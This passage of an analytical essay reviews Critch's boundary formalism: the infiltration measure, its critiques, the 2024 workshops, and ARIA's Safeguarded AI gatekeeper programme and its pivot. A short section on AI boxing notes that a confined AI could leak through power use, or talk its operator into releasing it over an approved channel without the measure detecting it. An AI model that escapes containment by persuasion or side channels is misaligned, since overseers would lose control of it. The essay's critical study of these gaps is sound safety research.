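A small example shows how the measure behaves. The viscera are a single bit, and the boundary never changes. At each step the environment flips a fair coin that the system can't perceive. The bit stays at 0 unless the boundary leaks, which happens with probability $e$. When it leaks, the bit copies the coin, with heads as 1.

The inner bit is then 1 with probability $e/2$. If you know the coin shows tails, you know the bit will be 0. If you know it shows heads, the bit will be 1 with probability $e$. Writing $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, the infiltration at each step is

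$$h(e/2)-\tfrac12\,h(e).$$

This is 0 bits at $e=0$, about 0.05 at $e=0.1$, about 0.31 at $e=0.5$, and 1 at $e=1$. So far the measure is sensible, since a leakier boundary always scores higher. The decision rule is consistent with this. At $e=0.5$, the best rule can predict a 1 only a quarter of the time, and its average error is the same 0.31 bits.

If the boundary leaks every time but the coin lands heads only once in a thousand flips, infiltration falls to about 0.01 bits, even though the environment completely controls the inner bit. If the coin always lands heads, infiltration is zero, because an inner bit that is always 1 leaves nothing to predict. For the same reason, infiltration would be zero for a poison that seeps into someone at a constant rate.

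Janzing and colleagues describe this as a difference between factual and potential influence. Mutual information measures the influence that actually varies in the data. Channel capacity, the most information that any choice of inputs could send, measures the influence the environment could have, and it would be 1 bit for each of these coins. They prefer mutual information, partly because rare inputs make capacity hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason in statistics, but people worried about AI care a great deal about inputs that have rarely or never occurred.

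They also show that conditional mutual information can be zero despite a strong influence when one variable is an exact copy of another. For example, if a toxic gas's smell tracks its concentration exactly, then given what the victim smells, the conditional mutual information between the concentration and the amount in the blood is zero, even though the gas is entering the blood. Their own measure would detect this influence because it calculates how much the joint distribution changes when the causal arrow is cut. It would still miss the steady poison, because for a single cause and effect it equals ordinary mutual information.

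Errors in the other direction are possible too. *Information Flows?* (2015) criticises transfer entropy, a close relative of infiltration, arguing that conditioning on a variable does not subtract its influence. For example, a person might hear an encrypted message while the key leaks to them in some other way. Neither reveals the message alone, but together they do, and transfer entropy counts all of that information as coming from the leak. This matters less for Critch, since the key in this example really has bypassed the senses.

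### Surgeons, attackers and con artists

Even a perfect measure of influence would not measure harm. One bit can switch on a lamp or stop a pacemaker, and the formula has no term for the difference. An emergency surgeon who opens the abdomen of an unconscious stranger can get the same score as an attacker who makes the same cut in someone asleep.

Being able to predict an event lowers its infiltration score, whether or not the person wants it. Consent lowers the score only when it makes the event more predictable, as when a patient agrees to an operation and so expects it. If guards beat a prisoner on an exact timetable, the beatings add nothing to infiltration because the prisoner can predict them. A volunteer in a blinded drug trial, who has agreed to receive either the drug or salt water with equal chance, can score a full bit. In this pair of cases, the measure wrongly ranks the drug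 trial as the greater infiltration.

Persuasion is a harder problem. A con artist's phone call reaches the victim through the ear, which belongs to $P$, and both formulas take $P$ as given, so the call scores zero however much it changes the victim's mind. One commenter remarked that knowing you can only be hijacked through your senses doesn't help much. The same gap appears when Critch applies boundaries to AI boxing, which means confining an AI to a sealed computing environment. Critch recommends defining the box by information flow, which would expose an AI that sends signals through its power consumption. But an AI that talks its operator into letting it out, using only the approved text channel, would count as exfiltrating nothing.

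For Critch, a boundary can be crossed without being violated. He gives the example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then information has crossed Bailey's boundary but Alex has not violated it. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* extends the idea to an electrician you let into your home to repair a thermostat. The electrician may joke about your phone conversation but may not hack the thermostat to send emails from your account, even though a thermostat is electrical.

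Most people would agree with these verdicts, and the reply does separate a planned operation from a stabbing. But it has no formula behind it, and the formulas Critch does give cannot easily supply one. A decision rule describes what a system does, including what it does when someone deceives it. When the con artist's victim transfers the money, the victim's rule still produces the decision to pay, just as Bailey's rule produced the decision to open up. To tell the two cases apart, Critch would need a way to say which of a system's decisions count as its own, which philosophers have long debated. The unconscious patient raises the opposite problem, because the patient's rule produces no decision and the surgeon should still operate.

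Critch acknowledges part of this gap. Beliefs have rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, but nobody has an equivalent for preferences, so it is unclear when one party may influence what another wants. Critch looks for an answer in embryology, where cells open and close channels to each other as they build a body. David Dalrymple hopes to use boundaries to state formally what an AI must not do to people, but he said in a written exchange that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics of Critch's protocols for opening boundaries.

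### Things that move

The best-known technical objection comes from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Abram Demski (2023) presented it in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* as a reason the whole approach was doomed. Suppose that each variable in a model is the state of one small region of space at one moment, and that a grasshopper will hop left or right depending on whether a shadow falls on it. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, which the modeller must choose without knowing which way the grasshopper will go. If the inside includes both landing spots, it also includes some empty air. If it includes neither, it loses the grasshopper at the first hop. The modeller could instead give the grasshopper its own variable that follows it around, but that requires having already found the grasshopper, which makes the blanket unnecessary.

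Demski later marked the post "no longer endorsed" because John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a reply that the argument covers only blankets made of nodes in the model's graph. Any random variable can be a blanket if the two sides are independent once you know it. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a random variable, even though it refers to different places at different times.

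After the withdrawal, Wentworth granted in the discussion under *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that the simplest version of the approach still has no way to represent where the agent is. Demski added that nodes in a causal graph have causes and effects, while an arbitrary random variable does not. Critch needs those causes and effects to tell perception from action. Another participant suggested building a second, higher-level causal model whose variables are complicated functions of the low-level ones, with interventions on one level matching interventions on the other. This might work, but someone would have to build the higher-level model for each case.

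In Part 3a, the four components are functions of the entire state of the world, so they can track a grasshopper wherever it goes. Eisenstat's argument therefore does not refute Part 3a, but it shows how much the definition assumes. Before anyone can calculate infiltration for a bacterium, they need a function that specifies what the bacterium's insides are in every possible state of the world.

### Who chooses the variables and the clock

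Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames, an earlier formalism for splitting a world into an agent and its environment, had already raised a more general version of this problem in *Boundaries vs Frames*. The post uses "boundary" for a division of the world's objects into those inside and those outside, and "frame" for a division of the world's possible states into independent factors. For example, the only way to separate two coins as objects is to put one on each side. But you can also describe their state completely by saying how the first coin landed and whether the second matches it. If both coins are fair, those two facts are independent, so this is a legitimate frame, even though "whether they match" is not located in either coin.

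Garrabrant thinks frames are more basic, because genes, memes and algorithms are not made of a fixed set of atoms, and because a modeller who starts with a list of objects has already done half of the modelling. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted to keep the word "boundary" for both. In a list that Lakin reproduces, Critch's examples include the lasting separation of two social groups, which is hard to express in terms of particles. Garrabrant accepted this broader usage, so they no longer really disagree about the words. But allowing frames adds many more ways to divide up the same world, and Critch's definition gives no rule for choosing among them.

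Actions and perceptions also don't always separate cleanly. In a handshake, both people control the position of each hand. When Garrabrant raised this kind of difficulty, Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to decide which side controls each feature more. This always gives an answer, but Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

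*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. When a person holds a stick, you can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of its environment. Almost every agent allows several such boundaries, and the choice can change important properties, including which policy is best for the agent.

In philosophy of science, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that users of Friston's theory confuse a statistical model with the system it describes. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a property of a statistical model that is useful to the modeller, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary. They argue that the success of statistical models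 is no evidence for physical boundaries, and that anyone who wants such boundaries needs extra philosophical premises, which then provide most of the support for the claim.

This criticism applies only partly to Critch. Part 3a starts from Pearl's causal diagrams, and Critch draws no grand conclusions about life or mind from them. But Critch insists that the four components describe everything in the world without simplification. Nobody can measure everything, so in practice the score will describe someone's simplified model. A published commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues replied that a general theory of agents need not give a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is not arbitrary. This answer works well for science, where different questions call for different models, but less well if boundaries are meant to settle disputes between parties who share no values, since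 each party can choose the model that suits it.

The length of a time step is also a free choice, and a small example suggests that it matters, although Critch says it is not crucial. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin at every step. The eye copies the result one step later, and the brain copies the eye one step after that. If we measure the system at every step, the boundary is perfect, because the brain's next state depends only on the eye. If we measure it at every second step, a coin flip gets from the environment to the brain between two measurements without showing in the eye at the first of them. Infiltration is then 1 bit, so ordinary eyesight counts as a boundary crossing only because of the longer time step.

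Garrabrant generally avoids models in which things persist through linear time and expects a better theory of time to change the theory of boundaries. Dalrymple called the single global clock "clearly inadequate" and preferred a partial order, which records only whether one event causally precedes another. A partial order would remove the arbitrary step length, but infiltration would need a new formula because the current one compares time $t$ with time $t+1$.

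### Finding a boundary in data

An algorithm might choose the components instead of a researcher choosing them by hand. Beck and Ramstead (2025), working in Friston's tradition, built such an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They concede that having a Markov blanket cannot be what makes something an object, because every element of a system has one at every moment. Searching through all the candidate blankets is also NP-hard, even when the blankets stand still, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They therefore look for the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system moves.

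Their algorithm labels each observed element as inside, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time, so it can handle moving things in practice as well as in principle. On a simulated burning fuse, it usually labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, although the material in the flame was constantly changing. An older method with fixed blankets does badly on moving things. On Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, it always picked out the middle ball, however the balls were swinging.

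However, the new algorithm sometimes gave different results for the same system. For the cradle, it commonly labelled either the moving balls as the object or the stationary balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. For the fuse, it sometimes labelled the burned remains as the object. Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best statistical score, which is reasonable if you want a compact description. They also say that the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction", because it assumes simple linear dynamics.

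Beck and Ramstead's simulated cell is the most relevant test for Critch's purposes. Two of the five objects the algorithm found in it were a simple membrane and a complex membrane, which were the same membrane before and after it grew rotating arms. The algorithm split the nucleus in two in the same way. Beck and Ramstead see this as a useful way to mark a change of phase, but it is a serious error for someone who wants an AI to protect a living thing as it grows, because the algorithm replaces the object to be protected with a new one halfway through.

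After choosing the components, someone still has to estimate the score. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in a simulated chemical mixture whose spots grow and divide like cells. It uses conditional mutual information, as Critch does, and takes the net flow of two chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket. The estimator could not handle the full chemical fields, because such estimates get much worse as the number of variables grows. A person is far more complicated than a spot. Even a crude summary of someone's inner state, actions and perceptions in thirty yes-or-no features has over a billion possible combinations, and the formula requires the probabilities of what happens next for each combination that occurs.

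If you simplify the description of the inside and the outside but leave the blanket alone, you can only lose information, so a positive score still proves that there is a leak, but a score of zero proves little. Simplifying the blanket can cause errors in either direction, including finding a leak where there is none.

Another approach is to ask what would happen under interference instead of relying on what usually happens. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) does this for cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple update rules, where patterns have no membranes to mark them out. Its criteria cover every possible disturbance of a region while the rest of the grid is held fixed, so they do not depend on a distribution like $\phi$. They would count a steady poison as an influence, because changing the dose would change the victim. The theory also treats being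 an individual as a matter of degree. One can try every disturbance in a small automaton, but doing so with a person would be impossible and unethical.

### A stated problem and a usable definition

Critch's definition can be used once someone has fixed the variables, the clock, the probabilities and the way of combining scores over time. Anyone who works through the one-bit example at $e=0.5$ will get 0.31 bits. Engineers might be able to apply the formula to software they can reset and rerun as often as they like, such as an AI in a sealed environment. They would learn about hidden channels but nothing about persuasion.

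For a person, a family or a country, nobody has fixed these things. Two competent people could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on whether someone had crossed a boundary, without either making a mistake. The definition therefore fails the second of the five tests in the cases Critch most wants it for. More careful measurement would not fix this, because the two people would still disagree even if both had perfect data.

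The work does not yet offer a stated problem either. Critch suspects that a theorem could show that groups of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries, but nobody can prove or refute this without a definition of respect. The most obvious alternative is to find the division of the world with the least leakage, but this has a useless solution in which the viscera contain the entire universe, the environment is empty, and both scores are zero.

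It seems feasible to study a narrower problem in a small simulated world with two kinds of organism. Someone could specify exactly which boundary crossings each organism's rule permits, then test whether organisms that avoid all other crossings survive longer than those that do not. The result would not settle what counts as consent between people, but outsiders could work on the problem, and either result is possible.

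## Boundaries: what the workshops and the British programme produced

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, had a more immediate use for boundaries than a simulated world. He was designing Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and he wanted rules about the treatment of people that a computer could check. By May 2026 the programme was about verified software and did not include Critch's boundaries. Nobody had tried the idea, so its absence does not show that it failed.

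### What Dalrymple wanted

In statements from 2022 and 2023, collected in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, Dalrymple proposed keeping a very capable AI in a box rather than teaching it everything people value. People would take out only its plans for limited tasks, after checking each plan against a mathematical model of the world.

The check needs a list of things that must not happen. Each item gives a possible course of events a score of zero or less. Dalrymple's "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" holds that there is a list people can understand for which keeping all the scores near zero is feasible and would make human survival likely. He was optimistic about this largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

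Such a list could leave out most of ethics. An AI that guarded people's boundaries could stop them dying from violence or pandemics. It probably could not stop them dying of cancer, since a tumour grows inside the Markov blanket and treating the tumour would mean crossing it. Dalrymple accepted this limit because the list only had to prevent catastrophe.

He also imagined a "night watchman", a single AI that would give everyone basic security and do nothing else. If $b_i$ is the score for violations of person $i$'s boundaries and $r_i$ is the score for any shortfall in that person's access to natural resources, both zero at best, the watchman would maximise

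$$U=\min_i\,\min(b_i,\,r_i).$$

Because only the worst score counts, the watchman could never justify hurting one person badly to spare many others a smaller harm. But if one prisoner is suffering terribly somewhere the watchman cannot reach, $U$ stays at that prisoner's score, so the watchman gains nothing by preventing lesser violations against anyone else.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (February 2024), Dalrymple told Lakin that the ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He took this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. An AI might exclude people from cooperation, for example, if it predicted them so well that it came to treat them as part of the environment. Boundaries could pick out the humans in its world model, and the AI would then have to treat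 them as players in a cooperative game. Dalrymple said he had not thought much about this direction. He also agreed that boundaries would not cover everything, and that someone would have to specify clean air and clean water separately.

The largest gap concerned consent. Dalrymple thought that Critch's "boundary protocols", the rules for opening a boundary, would be strictly better than boundaries alone. Without them, he thought, an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even when the patient had agreed. He still lacked the mathematics for these protocols and hoped Critch would supply it at a workshop a few days later.

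Evan Miyazono, who co-organised that workshop, raised harder cases in a comment, asking when a baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much alcohol you can feed someone before it becomes one. Miyazono suggested that where several boundaries are possible, people could choose among them, for example by following existing law. That would make a system easier to deploy, but what counts as a violation would then depend on the law, and Critch had hoped that parties with no shared values could agree on this without relying on law.

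### Two workshops

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place on 10–12 February 2024. *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) had listed its questions, including what a boundary protocol is formally, how to make Critch's definition independent of physical time, and which empirical projects could soonest help test boundary-based safety methods. Lakin later reported that there were thirteen participants, including Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant and Demski. Jeff Beck also attended, a year before publishing the algorithm that finds moving blankets in data. The workshop may have influenced that algorithm, but Beck and Ramstead thank only Friston in their acknowledgements.

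The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April. Its organisers wanted a more concrete model, so they invited people with more mathematical training, many of them specialists in category theory, the study of how structures relate and combine. Few people attended both workshops, and Dalrymple could not attend the second.

On the second day Nathaniel Virgo, who studies artificial life, gave a talk on control theory, and the group liked it so much that they spent much of the remaining time on related ideas. According to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's write-up, a few people went through the talk slowly that afternoon, listed its key words and symbols, and found that each of them was silently translating these into a different branch of mathematics. Virgo had ordinary sets in mind, while others were thinking of polynomial functors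 or fibrations. The writer had come to argue about what "boundary" and "boundary violation" meant, but the group did not yet agree on the meaning of "system" or "dynamics".

The write-up proposes a remedy from the mathematician David Jaz Myers's theory of systems. In this theory, an interface is a type of connection, a system is something that has an interface, and an interaction is a rule for wiring systems together into a larger one. This vocabulary is precise, but the write-up postpones defining "time" and "part of the system" and does not define a violation. The writer thought another workshop could make meaningful progress only if its organisers defined such terms beforehand.

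Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about the law of requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The organisers also came away with a useful distinction between a physical boundary, such as skin, and a range of conditions in which something can live, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. Critch's scores concern physical boundaries, but a fever can push a person's temperature fatally out of range without anything new crossing their skin.

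Afterwards Miyazono described a problem that seemed concrete enough to solve. Suppose scientists build two models that can be combined with others, and someone specifies a boundary violation in one of them. It should be possible to identify the same violation in the other. Miyazono added that solving this could lead well away from Critch's four-part division of the world. The problem is better defined than most that the workshops discussed, but it starts with a violation already defined in the first model, and Dalrymple needed to know what counts as a violation.

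### A theorem about regulators

Virgo's talk was about the good regulator theorem. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. They proved this only for regulators that are no more complex than necessary, and researchers in artificial life have since built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and two colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model.

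A thermostat shows how it works (the numbers are invented). A room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 24 °C and on when it falls to 20 °C, and it senses nothing else. People want the room to stay between 19 and 25 °C. Once the system is running, the heater is on only at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C and off only at 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C.

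An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. Suppose the heater runs for another minute and the thermostat does not sense 24. Anyone who held that belief could work out that the room is now at 21, 22 or 23. These temperatures are all within the range that "on" stands for, so the interpretation is consistent. The thermostat does not record that 20 is no longer possible, but the definition allows forgetting.

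In general, let $x$ be a state of the agent and $y$ a state of its environment. The observer chooses a good set $G$ of acceptable pairs $(x,y)$. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of pairs that is not empty, lies inside $G$, and can never be left once the system is in it. The beliefs that the observer attributes to the agent in state $x$ are

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, with a given $R$ and $G$, exactly when these beliefs always imply that its goal is being met and update consistently as it acts and senses. The proof is short because the beliefs are what they describe as the set $R$ "in disguise".

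The result is correct and quite general, but it shows less than the title suggests. By this definition, even a doorstop has a model of its environment. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because a doorstop has only one state and so always "believes" the same thing. A detective's attributed beliefs, by contrast, would change with every clue. They think there is much more to say about what separates trivial interpretations from nontrivial ones. A measure of this would be valuable, because most of the interesting systems are somewhere between a doorstop and a detective.

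The theorem also does not help to find boundaries, because it applies only after an observer has decided which system to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies and what it is trying to do. It covers deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to probabilistic ones, whereas Critch's scores all involve probabilities. They suggest that researchers could study every possible division of a system into agent and environment at once, or look for a numerical way to rank the divisions. Either would bear directly on Critch's problem, but the paper does neither.

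The evidence does not support counting the theorem as a product of the second workshop, although Virgo, Martin Biehl and Manuel Baltieri all took part. Virgo was already speaking about the subject there, and the idea of interpreting a system's states as beliefs goes back to a 2021 paper. In their acknowledgements, Virgo and colleagues thank two other researchers for discussions but do not mention the workshop. They say the work arose partly from an effort to remove the approximations from Friston's theory.

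### The nearest thing to a measurement

As of December 2026, no published code, experiment or paper appears to compute Critch's infiltration for a real system, or to train an AI to protect a boundary as he defines it. The closest is *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, the October 2026 study of simulated chemical spots that divide like cells. In it, John Pearson tested Friston's claims, not an idea about AI safety, and compared the inside and outside of a spot at the same moment, whereas Critch's formula compares one moment with the next.

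The spots failed the test, which required a spot's inside and outside to be independent once the flow of chemicals across its edge was known. Conditioning on the flow raised the dependence between them by 73%, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so knowing the flow lets you infer one side from the other. For example, if the difference is 3 and the inside is at 10, the outside is at 7. Pearson then tried conditioning on the concentrations at the edge itself, which reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

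A thicker boundary did work. When Pearson conditioned on a band of surrounding fluid about as wide as the spot's radius, the spot was almost independent of everything beyond the band. But he got the same result for discs of empty fluid, with a thinner band. So in this system a good statistical boundary is easy to find, and finding one is very little evidence that there is anything inside worth protecting. Critch's definition has a similar problem with rocks. For someone in Dalrymple's position, this means a boundary detector would also need an independent way to recognise people.

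### Safeguarded AI without boundaries

Lakin ended the February 2024 exchange by linking it to Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, but the programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), neither uses boundaries in Critch's sense nor cites Critch.

The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" out of AI systems. Some would help scientists to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, together with a specification of what counts as safe. Others would train a controller, say for an electricity grid, and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A simple program that people can verify by hand would check the proof, and only then would anyone deploy the controller. Dalrymple gave an example of a specification, which in simplified notation is

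$$\Pr\big(\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}_{\mathrm{AI}}(v)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}_{\mathrm{nothing}}(v)\big)<10^{-4}.$$

The chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be less than one in ten thousand. This comparison with doing nothing improves on infiltration, which has no term for harm. But "Harmed" has no definition here, so the modellers have to supply one for each application.

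Boundaries could have supplied that definition. Dalrymple probably left them out because the programme did not need them yet. He wanted early applications where experts already broadly agreed on the science and the difficulty lay in the number of components to manage, such as balancing a grid or running a supply chain. Engineers can define harm in a power grid as a blackout or an overloaded line without a theory of personal autonomy. The omission was not a rejection, since the document first appeared in the same month as the exchange with Lakin and the first workshop.

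The programme and the second workshop both involved category theory. Dalrymple's open questions for theorists were mostly about how to combine different kinds of model and whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could yield one for the whole. Both he and the Topos write-up drew on Myers's work. ARIA also funded Matteo Capucci, who was fourth author on the 2025 regulator theorem paper.

In November 2025, ARIA redirected the programme to building better tools for mathematical proof, which any capable model could use. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. He told colleagues that he would probably reject every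 applicant. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop the funding call, and they stopped it shortly before applications closed.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for grids, supply chains and similar systems in favour of cybersecurity. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency describes one hypothesis as falsified, namely that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dalrymple then became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became its director.

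In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason besides the speed of AI progress, which is that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Such agreement mattered a great deal to the original plan, as a small game in Dalrymple's thesis shows. Two developers each choose gatekeepers or mainstream AI, and with his illustrative numbers their expected payoffs are as follows.

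| Own choice | Other developer uses gatekeepers | Other developer uses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer does better using gatekeepers only if the other developer uses them too. The two options are equally good when the chance that the other developer will use gatekeepers is 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Below that, a developer who cares only about these payoffs would choose mainstream AI, even if every theorem behind the gatekeeper were sound.

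Ammann's version is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software, hardware designs and control systems with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. It keeps the comparison with doing nothing, but it still has no boundaries in Critch's sense. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a programme demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is a boundary in the everyday sense, and it is one of Critch's own examples. Engineers know where a firewall is and specify in advance what may pass through it. Critch's theory has to define where a person's boundary is and what may cross it, and it has not done either.

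ARIA cancelled parts of its programme because events had made them obsolete, but the work on boundaries was not among those parts. No experiment refuted Dalrymple's hope for boundaries, and no change of plan interrupted successful work on them. Nobody has published an answer to the questions that the workshops left open.

### Results, users and decisions

The third test is whether a theory has produced a result that could have come out otherwise, and Critch's boundaries have produced none. Pearson's experiment could have gone either way, and he reported a clear negative result, but it tested a condition from a different theory. The regulator theorem has been proved, but it takes the boundary as given.

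The results on the fourth test, use by outsiders, are more mixed. Garrabrant and Demski improved the idea by criticising it, and mathematicians who did not work for Critch spent several days on it, which satisfies the part of the test that concerns correction. But no outsider has used Critch's definition to achieve a goal of their own. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm has done better, since *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies it to product design, treating the surface of a cup as the blanket. But even in that case, the algorithm finds whichever blanket best fits the data, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean or do.

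Boundaries fail the fifth test. Few people were better placed than Dalrymple to change a decision about AI on the basis of boundaries, but ARIA's decisions in 2025 and 2026 all had other causes.

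## Hierarchical agency: which parts have become theorems

Critch published a definition that people could try out and criticise. Kulveit started with a list of requirements for a definition, and in 2024 told Filan that looking for one was "a bit of a moonshot". The work closest to an answer came from outside Kulveit's group. It treats agents as probability distributions and studies when several can form a whole that leaves every member better off. Most of its theorems are solid, but they cover only a small part of what Kulveit wanted to describe.

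### What Kulveit is asking for

Kulveit wants one kind of mathematics that could describe, for example, a software firm, its engineering and sales departments, and the people in them. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit gives three requirements for this mathematics.

The first requirement is that the objects at every level have the same type. If a theory treats a firm's departments as agents, it must treat the firm as an agent too. A theory fails this requirement if the departments vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent. Kulveit calls a theory that meets the requirement "scale-free". The theory must also be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between the firm and a department, or a firm that gains agency by reducing that of its staff. Finally, the objects must represent beliefs and goals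 as well as actions. The firm may believe things that its staff do not, and it may have goals about its staff, such as wanting them to be more loyal.

Kulveit would most like a formalism that can express kindness, including what it means for a firm to be kind to its staff or for a person to be kind to their own conflicting desires.

None of this settles when a group counts as an agent, and Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory answer. The working rule is still Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a group as an agent when ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. Saying that a firm wants to enter the German market predicts a lot of what it will do, but no similarly short description works for a crowd in a shopping centre. The group does not have to be powerful. In reply to a commenter, Kulveit gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which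 has some agency but not much.

Two observers may disagree about how useful such a description is. A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a sharper criterion, under which a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose the firm's two departments each toss a coin to choose Monday or Tuesday for an announcement. Each toss can show intent, because a department that expects the other to thwart any definite choice does best by being unpredictable. The two tosses together cannot show intent by the firm, because whatever the firm wanted, it could do at least as well by picking its favourite of the four combinations outright. The reviewer called this model extremely simplistic, but anyone who applies it to the same list of choices and outcomes will get the same answer.

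### Why alignment might need it

Kulveit mainly applies hierarchical agency to values that change. Developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and one can think of the result as a group of smaller AIs that each track one aim. These parts interact as training continues, and the model may help prepare the data for its further training. In the firm, sales might gradually take over and leave engineering short of staff, or the two might reach an arrangement that both trust. Kulveit sees the same range of outcomes in people, some of whom run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives.

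Freezing an AI's values at the start would prevent a takeover by one part, but it would also prevent the AI from learning better values. Kulveit would therefore like to specify a fair process for changing them. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Filan told Kulveit, who had asked about the proposal's equations, that it doesn't have any.

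A developer could instead describe the process in ordinary language, as developers already do with honesty. Kulveit replies that the training then depends on how the model interprets the words. An instruction to reduce a particular mathematical distance between two distributions keeps its meaning however hard you train, but the meaning of "make what you read less surprising" may drift. Kulveit thinks verbal instructions work in current methods because the training that uses them is fairly shallow. This is a good argument for being exact where possible, but it doesn't show that kindness can be defined mathematically.

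The other application is to firms and states that need people less as AI does more of their thinking. Kulveit's group later developed this worry in its work on gradual disempowerment, whose argument does not rely on the missing mathematics.

### What existing theories can and cannot do

Kulveit argues that new mathematics is needed because existing mathematics falls short, which is only partly true. Kulveit thinks game theory works for agents on the same level, but economists have long used it to model a firm and an employee as two players, with the firm choosing a pay scheme that makes hard work worthwhile. These models treat the firm as an owner separate from the employee, so Kulveit's complaint still holds for the relation between a firm and an employee who is part of it.

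Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences. Kulveit told Filan that it handles only the upward direction, from members to group, and that the result is usually a different type of thing from the members. The second claim is too strong. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, then under fairly mild assumptions the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The firm is then the same type of agent as its departments, but it has no wishes except theirs, so it cannot want them to be more loyal unless they already want that.

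Markets are a better model, because influence flows both ways between the market and its traders. Filan mentioned models that treat a single mind as an auction in which small agents bid to control the next action. Kulveit likes these models but finds them too restrictive, because the agents can only bid, while real departments also advise each other, make side deals and sabotage things. An agent that thinks slowly may also lose every auction, though Filan pointed out that in one such model every agent gets a regular allowance, so even an unlucky one can eventually bid again. Kulveit also considered Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, but the objects in them have no goals.

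Kulveit prefers to start from active inference. If you expect to be holding a cup of tea and you are not, you can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. In this theory, a goal is an expectation held too firmly to drop, so goals and beliefs are the same type of thing. Predictions pass down through the levels, and errors pass back up. Kulveit told Filan that the theory could not yet describe hierarchical agents.

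*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) provides some evidence for that caution. It simulates active-inference agents playing games against each other. Each agent chooses actions that keep its "expected free energy" low, which roughly means limiting how far it expects to miss its goals and how uncertain it expects to remain. The paper found that the group as a whole does not necessarily minimise this quantity. So even if each department is an active-inference agent, the firm may not be one. Some other way of combining the departments might still work, but someone would have to find it.

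### Ngo's coalitions

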